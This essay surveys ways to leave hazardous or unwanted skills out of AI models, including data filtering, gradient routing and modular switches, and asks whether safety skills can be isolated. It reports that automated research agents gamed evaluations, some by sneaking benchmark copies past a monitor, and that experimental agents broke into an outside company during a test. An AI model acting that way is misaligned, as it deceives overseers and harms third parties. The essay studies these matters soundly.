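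O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the test. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second version in which the model judges each answer separately, so it can't compare them. On the second version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

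O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, over ten times as many as models given safeguards after training. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot for anyone who can run 100. They think good training text would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

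Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance. But the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the test could hardly show a large effect. They found no significant drop in prose, code, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the results in mathematics were noisier.

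Chen and colleagues also found it hard to judge a filter in advance. Of the six classifiers they tried, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on artificial test documents. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used a smaller model and tried adding Sonnet as a second check. The model trained on data filtered with that check answered slightly more of the hazardous questions correctly than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

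Some companies already filter the training data of models they release. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weights model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), describes removing harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". O'Brien and colleagues complain that no developer has explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

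### Filtering single tokens

A document can be harmless overall and still teach something unwanted. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but the model learned some French because a few of those documents quoted an occasional French sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to explain why they filtered tokens instead of whole documents.

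The researchers wanted to leave medicine out of a language model while keeping biology. A classifier labelled each token after reading the text on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In the stronger of two versions, they replaced every medical token with a placeholder and left the rest of the document unchanged. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

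If an unfiltered model needs only a thirtieth of its full training computation to predict medical text as well as the filtered model does, filtering has caused a slowdown of 30. For the largest models, filtering documents gave a slowdown of about 30, and replacing tokens gave more than 7,000. Replacing tokens therefore left the model predicting medical text roughly as well as an unfiltered model does very early in training. This doesn't make its answers 7,000 times worse, because a model improves fastest at that stage.

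On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored around chance. The token-filtered models scored slightly lower in biology and not noticeably lower in other sciences or the humanities. They answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, according to the language model that graded them. One wrong answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

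Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because a larger model might be expected to learn more from whatever slips through. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from a few missed examples. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights. Even a small rise in the classifier's error rate weakened the filter considerably. In larger models, filtering more aggressively made up for much of this but somewhat weakened their other abilities.

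### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering the training data produces one model with a fixed set of skills, so a hospital that wants a version with medical knowledge needs a second training run. *Gradient routing* avoids this by controlling which weights each piece of text can change. The developer can then delete the weights that hold one subject after training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method, and Shilov and colleagues improved it.

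Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and set out to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved a small group of weights for it. The training then treated three kinds of article differently:

- Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
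- All remaining articles could change any weight.

Setting the reserved weights to zero after training produced a model that, at any given level of general ability, was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed 5% or 6% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general ability.

They also measured how much more training on a mix of biology and other articles each model needed to match the unfiltered one. RMU, the unlearning method in the table, scrambles a trained model's internal states when it processes text on the unwanted subject.

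| Method | Training steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 350 | 92 million |

The approach works well even with imperfect labels. In a separate test with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 1/150 of the unlabelled amount. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly changed the reserved weights even though nobody directed it there, presumably because those weights already handled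 Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, but the largest model had only 64 million weights.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this to several subjects at once. They added four small modules to each layer of a model with 800 million weights, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Anyone running the model can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 capability profiles. Switching a module off removed its subject about as well as filtering would have, and the model's general skills stayed close to those of an ordinary model. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion weights, and the gap on the removed subject grew as the models got larger.

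The separation is not always strict. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text, but in the 800-million-weight model they were also trained on about half of the batches on the four subjects. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in any of its Claude models. It also notes that the experiments measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it does real tasks.

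### Models limited to old text

A cutoff date is the simplest filter. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. The model still did reasonably well on tests of language understanding. They also built a set of 2,344 historical events to test its knowledge and check whether later information had leaked into its training data.

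Other groups have done the same for different languages and dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) covers Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) covers classical Chinese. *Wieszcz-XIX* also lists the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and several series of models with a new cutoff each year. Forecasting researchers want the yearly models because a model can't be tested fairly on predicting events that are already in its training data.

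These models lack far more than one skill. A model whose training text ends in 1913 was trained on nothing about penicillin or computer programming. But it can follow a sentence, so that ability doesn't depend on anything written since, and a developer who wanted to remove it would have to remove nearly all the training text. The model's failures are harder to interpret, because it was also trained on much less text than a modern model of its size could have been. Testing whether it can learn programming from a few examples in its prompt would be more informative, because that would distinguish a skill missing from its training text from one it can't learn.

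A model trained only on old text can still lose its cutoff when developers tune it to answer questions, because tuning normally uses modern conversations, which would introduce modern words and facts. Luo and colleagues therefore restricted every answer in the tuning data to vocabulary from the historical documents.

### A gap inside a genome model

Developers can also leave gaps in what a specialist model learns. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, it trained on over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of DNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those that infect bacteria.

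Leaving these viruses out of Evo 2's training data had the intended effect. ScienceBlog reports that the model performs poorly on them and does no better than chance at some tasks. Although Evo 2 is a specialist, this is a missing skill by the definitions used here, because a model that handles DNA from bacteria, plants and people would otherwise be expected to handle these viruses too.

Evo 2's developers could filter their data more easily than anyone filtering text can, because sequence databases generally record which organism a sequence came from, while web pages have no labels listing everything they could teach. The Arc Institute has published Evo 2's weights and training code, so others can train the model further. As with the language models, the important question is how much further training it would take to close this gap.

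### Which skills come out cleanly

The removed subjects, virology, medicine and nuclear physics, each have their own vocabulary, and most of what a model knows about them comes from documents that a classifier can recognise. O'Brien and colleagues attribute their filter's success to this. In their view, precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training text, so removing that part removes the knowledge. They contrast this with tendencies such as writing toxic text. When other researchers filtered out toxic material, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into writing it, probably because being rude requires no special facts.

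In their first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left out four of 48 topics, including stories about a deadline. A model that had never seen a deadline story still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model does after 65% of its training. On the same kind of scale, Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown would be about 0.01%. The models differ too much in size for a close comparison, but the reason for the gap is fairly clear. A deadline story has the same grammar, characters and plots as the others, so a model can learn most of what it needs from the remaining stories, through the transfer described earlier.

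Reasoning and planning should be much more like the deadline stories than like medicine. Models learn to reason from proofs, but also from court judgments, repair manuals and arguments in online forums. Recipes and military histories both contain plans. Filtering out only the obvious examples would probably remove very little planning, but filtering out every document that teaches it would leave very little to train on.

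Coding can only partly be left out of a language model. Code is easy to recognise, so a developer could remove most of it from the training data, and the model would lose the syntax and the standard libraries. It would keep the ability to break a problem into steps, which it also learns from other text. Roland and colleagues removed Lisp from a model that still reads other programming languages, which is a much smaller change than removing all programming.

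Even factual subjects overlap. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out biology articles, the model also got worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related problem with their method. Their classifier finds tokens about medicine, which aren't necessarily the tokens that make a model good at it.

None of these experiments tried to remove reasoning, planning or programming as a whole. The researchers picked subjects that a classifier could identify and a test could measure, so the successes are a biased sample, as are the known specialist systems.

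Chess is probably in between. Game records are easy to recognise, and a language model trained without them would presumably play worse when it moves without reasoning. But a reasoning model could still read the rules and work out a move, and the newer models' gains from longer reasoning suggest that this would help a good deal.

### Information supplied at the time of use

A filtered model can use facts given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read and apply them, as intended.

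The subjects that are easiest to remove are also easy to restore, because a search tool can find a paragraph containing the missing facts. General reasoning would be much harder to restore this way, but none of these experiments removed it.

O'Brien and colleagues reduced the problem by combining filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of the unwanted subject. Models with both defences resisted answering even when given the abstract. When the researchers both retrained a model on the subject and gave it the abstract, every defence failed.

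How much this matters depends on who has the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can give a model the right document could also have read it themselves, so the model adds less than it seems to. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit, by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material. That restriction doesn't apply to people who download an open model. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and expects that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

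That prediction goes beyond the evidence, since the largest filtered models described here have about 7 billion weights and the leading commercial models are much more capable. It is still plausible, because a more capable model needs less help from the document. Rathi and Radford think the developer would still have one advantage, because a model that has to work out a forbidden subject from first principles must reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring program much more text in which to notice the problem.

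## Whether safety-relevant skills could be isolated as chess was

Filtering tries to leave something out of a broad model. Several writers on AI safety would prefer to build strong systems with only the skills people want, and they often cite chess, Go or protein folding as evidence that this is possible.

### Proposals that build on specialists

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) set out the most developed version. It proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that each do a job, such as translating a text, designing an engine part or checking someone else's design. Drexler objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. One of the jobs in his collection is building new services, so the collection could eventually do anything an all-purpose agent could do.

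His strongest argument is that customers who can order any service would gain little from a self-modifying agent, which would be harder to build and control. People want specific jobs done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job needs every possible skill. Developers also have more ways to control separate parts. They can test each part alone, limit the information it receives and have independently built systems check one another.

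Drexler's argument requires that nearly every valuable skill can exist without general ability, but chess supports this for only one. Some of his proposed services would also draw on broad knowledge. He thinks the best translator would know a great deal of psychology, history and chemistry, and be trained to apply all of it to translation. Its narrow output would hide the rest of what it knows without removing it. Drexler later granted that he hadn't expected a single general technology to provide so many different services, though he also thinks that general models readily take on focused roles.

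Aguirre (2023), a physicist, argues that humanity should close the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. He calls systems that lack at least one of these properties "tools". In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he counts DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo among the least worrying kinds because it is capable but narrow and easy to control. He would also allow general systems that only answer questions, and composite systems in which people can follow what the parts are doing.

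Aguirre thinks humanity would lose surprisingly little by delaying general AI. He points out that nuclear physics already has physicists, and they need better instruments. He accepts that some cures would arrive later, but society could still build general AI once it knew how to do so safely, and rushing might leave no second chance. He also notes that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. A legal cap on computing power could therefore stop the largest general models without affecting specialized systems that need as little as AlphaFold did.

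Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *The Hopium Wars* that only machines would win a race between the United States and China to build general AI. He wants countries to pursue controllable tools instead. One reader objected that his definition of a tool would include independent agents, as long as someone could control them in some sense.

AlphaGo is fair evidence that the narrow tools on Aguirre's list could be built, but it is no evidence for the general question-answerer, which would need broad ability while lacking one skill, autonomy. Aguirre partly concedes this difficulty in a footnote, writing that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or capability tends to raise the other two.

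The most selective proposal is Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, which its author describes as work in progress. It would give an international project a monopoly on very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at developing catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could train everything else. Governments would use grants, prizes and purchase commitments to fund helpful skills, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. The author hopes for narrow superintelligence in these areas "just as we have narrow superintelligence in Chess and Go".

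The author expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do AI research by itself, so decision-makers would need the helpful tools before then. The author thinks enforcement looks feasible because only a handful of companies could afford such runs, so inspectors could audit each one. The law bans financial fraud without defining it precisely, and the author thinks it could do the same for AI research ability.

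This proposal assumes that developers can choose which skills a broad model has, which is the last step of the argument from narrow systems. Filtering training data has removed knowledge of factual subjects such as virology from small models, but AI research consists largely of programming and reasoning, which nobody has tried to remove entirely. Forethought also warns that third parties might restore the prohibited skills through extra training.

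### When a problem suits an AlphaFold-like system

Demis Hassabis has given a short list of conditions for a suitable problem. Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, names three:

- a massive space of combinations to search,
- a clear objective, meaning a number to optimise,
- a lot of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

A system can learn a model of the subject and use it to guide a search towards the objective. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and AlphaGo's network picked out the few moves worth examining. A typical protein has an estimated 10^300 possible shapes, and AlphaFold had about 170,000 measured structures to learn from. According to the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis described all of DeepMind's work on games and science as making this kind of search "tractable".

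The table applies his conditions to five skills that matter for AI safety. The verdicts are judgements, and only the first has much direct evidence supporting it.

| Skill | Large search space | Clear objective | Data or simulator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof and software verification | Yes | Yes, once someone has stated what to prove | A proof checker | Good fit |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | Yes | Good for crashes, weaker for repairs | The software itself | Good fit for finding, partial for repair |
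| Forecasting world events | Not mainly a search | Yes, but the score arrives late | Few resolved questions, no simulator | Poor fit |
| Interpretability | Yes | Only rough substitutes | The network itself | Partial fit |
| Open-ended alignment research | Yes | No | No | No fit |

Of the safety-relevant skills, formal proof is the closest to chess. A system that writes its proofs in Lean, as AlphaProof did, can practise without limit and get a reliable score each time. Software verification uses the same kind of proof to show that a program meets its specification. *Keep The Future Human* proposes verifying safety features this way, for example by proving that a person can shut a system down, and notes that verification already works for short programs and simple properties.

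The specification is the weak point, because a proof checker can't detect whether it states the right requirement. Suppose an engineer asks for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. The engineer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, but it is much harder to state in mathematics what counts as a person successfully shutting down an AI system.

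A system that looks for software flaws can use the software itself as the simulator, running it on millions of inputs and recording every crash. But a bank's website could show customers each other's statements without crashing, and a tester would have to know what the site is for to recognize the flaw. Repairs are harder to score than discoveries because a patch must also leave everything else working. A developer could stop a program from crashing on long names by making it reject them, which would lower the crash count even though the program should accept those names.

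Forecasting has a clear objective but a slow one. A common measure, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another says 0.6. The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, but on single questions the difference swings between +0.07 and −0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes roughly

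(2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340

independent questions before the advantage is twice its standard error. Stockfish's testers can play that many games very quickly, but a question about next year's elections takes a year to resolve.

A narrow system can forecast weather, which Hassabis lists among AI's scientific successes, because weather has decades of records, good physical simulations and a new result every day. The forecasts governments would want about wars, technologies and the effects of policies have none of these advantages. They also draw on knowledge of almost everything, so an excellent forecaster would probably be a broad system.

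*Interpretability* is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Researchers have a perfect simulator, since they can run the network and alter any part of it. But they have no agreed score for a good explanation, so they use substitutes, such as how well it predicts when part of the network becomes active. Suppose one part responds to negative numbers and also to a phrase that appears once in a million sentences. An explanation that mentions only the numbers would score almost perfectly but miss the phrase, which a safety researcher would most want to know about. A specialist AI could still do useful interpretability work, but it would be trained to improve the substitute score.

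*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems do what people intend. Some of its problems are open-ended, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. If nobody can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, there is no objective to optimise and no set of solved cases to learn from. Other problems are more tractable because researchers have already written tests for particular kinds of bad behaviour.

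### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to automate that more tractable part in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They picked ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each one, they chose a small open model that showed the failure and had agents look for a way to remove it through training.

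The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose language model. After a review of the literature, five of them worked in parallel on a failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and got a score. The agents shared their results and tried again. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or to use test questions in training.

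A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05 of the gaps, the ordinary average is 0.32 but the geometric mean is about 0.22. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark gets zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one test and ignoring the others. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions.

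The agents found a method that worked for all ten failures. The top methods also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new models did better in almost every comparison.

For a human baseline, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20%.

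Those figures overstate the agents' advantage. Each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents could learn from every attempt. The best AI result was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose the benchmarks and refine the methods the agents find. The agents do cost less, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

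The fixes also lowered scores on following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. The check rejected none of the fixes over these drops, because with so few test questions it could only reliably catch drops bigger than about 11 to 13 points. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Mostly an agent had trained the same model again, hoping to score higher by chance, though some tried to slip copies of the benchmark format past the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported result.

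Earlier work in 2026 had similar results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that reduces sycophancy and political bias through further training. In another study, Anthropic's agents beat human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, a problem on which progress could also be measured.

### What the study says about isolating the skill

The agents succeeded on a problem that meets all of Hassabis's conditions. There were many possible training methods, results could be scored on benchmarks, and a small model that trains in half an hour served as a simulator. This supports using his list as a guide to what AI can do well.

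The experiment doesn't show that alignment research can exist as an isolated skill, because Claude, a general-purpose model, did the work. It read papers, wrote code, interpreted results and defended its choices in prose, and nobody tried a specialist model. Some results also suggest that breadth mattered. On sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% when the researchers removed the literature review, though they ran each version only once. For power seeking, 95% of the proposed methods belonged to one published family. Much of the skill seems to consist of knowing and adapting earlier work, which is close to what general language models are trained for.

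A specialized program with no language ability might still do part of the job by searching for good mixtures of training data and settings. But someone would have to define what it searches over, and the 1,601 methods the agents tried would be a tiny training set compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess.

The study also shows a conflict in the selective approach. Proposing a training method, writing the code and running the experiment is AI research, which Forethought would restrict. A model needs that ability to do this alignment work, but could presumably use it to run the same loop with a mathematics benchmark in place of the deception ones, and make a more capable system. Chen, Wen and Kirchner even had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version reached 65% on a measure of good behaviour,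 close to the released model's 72%. If one skill produces both safety and capability, a developer can't advance safety alone by choosing which skills a system has, and must instead choose which experiments it may run.

### Whether agents will outcompete tools

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the best-known objection to tool AIs in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that a tool has to wait while a person reads its output and decides what to do, so a rival who lets the system act will be faster and cheaper. He added that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and where to use their computation.

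The alignment study illustrates the economic half of the argument. If a person had spent one hour approving each of the roughly 150 methods tried for a failure, the approvals would have added about 150 hours of work to a run that lasted at most 48 hours.

Drexler replies that speed matters less for the most important decisions. A government choosing a strategy can take a day to evaluate advice, and it has little reason to hand over the decision. He also accepts agents if they are stable and their tasks are bounded. His argument about speed seems right for strategy but leaves out much ordinary work, such as programming and customer service, where companies do gain from removing the person. Aguirre doesn't expect markets to prefer tools and wants legal limits to hold markets back. Those limits would have to withstand the pressure that Gwern describes.

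Gwern's argument counts less against narrow systems than against general ones. AlphaZero chooses which positions to examine and plays a whole game without consulting anyone, so it is an agent in the sense that matters for learning, yet it still only plays chess. But someone can turn a general model that only answers questions into an agent with a short program that carries out its suggestions and sends back the results. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a controlled test. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark described the systems now under discussion as having "goals on their own".

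### Research that nobody can score

A second objection is that the alignment problems people worry about most have no benchmark. A failure may be too new for anyone to have written a test, too rare to show up in one, or visible only after days of autonomous work. The agents would then have no score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner raise all of these possibilities and restrict their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

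The best reply is to turn more of the field into measurable problems, with people deciding what to measure and AI systems doing the optimising, as in the division of labour above. This would speed up a lot of useful work. But deciding what to measure requires understanding how a system might fail in ways nobody has listed, and a bad choice can mislead. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Using several benchmarks from different sources fixed this for known failures, but nobody would have an independent test for an unknown one.

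Drexler would divide the work among separate AI services that suggest, criticise and test ideas. Specialised systems could do some of those jobs, but a person or an AI still has to judge whether the combined result answers the original question. That judgement looks as hard to isolate as the skill of persuading a committee.

### Specialists that are dangerous themselves

A narrow system isn't automatically safe, and chess engines are harmless only because chess is. In the 2023 paper *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two risks. Language models mainly widen access, by helping people with little training understand and carry out work they otherwise couldn't. Biological design tools, which are specialized models trained on data such as protein sequences, mainly increase the worst harm possible, because a skilled group could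 use one to design something worse than nature or existing laboratories have produced. Such a tool can be dangerous even if it can't hold a conversation or pursue a goal.

According to Hassabis, DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in biosecurity and bioethics about AlphaFold. Drexler lists help for malicious users among the risks of AI services, but says other services might be able to detect and stop them. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrolled agent to a pet tiger.

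Defenders of specialist systems can reply that the dangers of these systems are at least easier to foresee. An inspector knows what a protein design tool does and can focus on its worst uses, whereas a general model could be misused in thousands of unrelated ways. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with viruses that infect animals and plants. These advantages shrink once anyone can download the weights, so Keep The Future Human calls for strong restrictions on which powerful systems developers may release.

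Flaw-finding is a difficult case for this defence. It is among the best suited of the five skills in the table to a specialist system, but its list of flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. Owners would need to get the list first and have time to make repairs. That depends on who controls access to the system, and making the system narrower wouldn't help.
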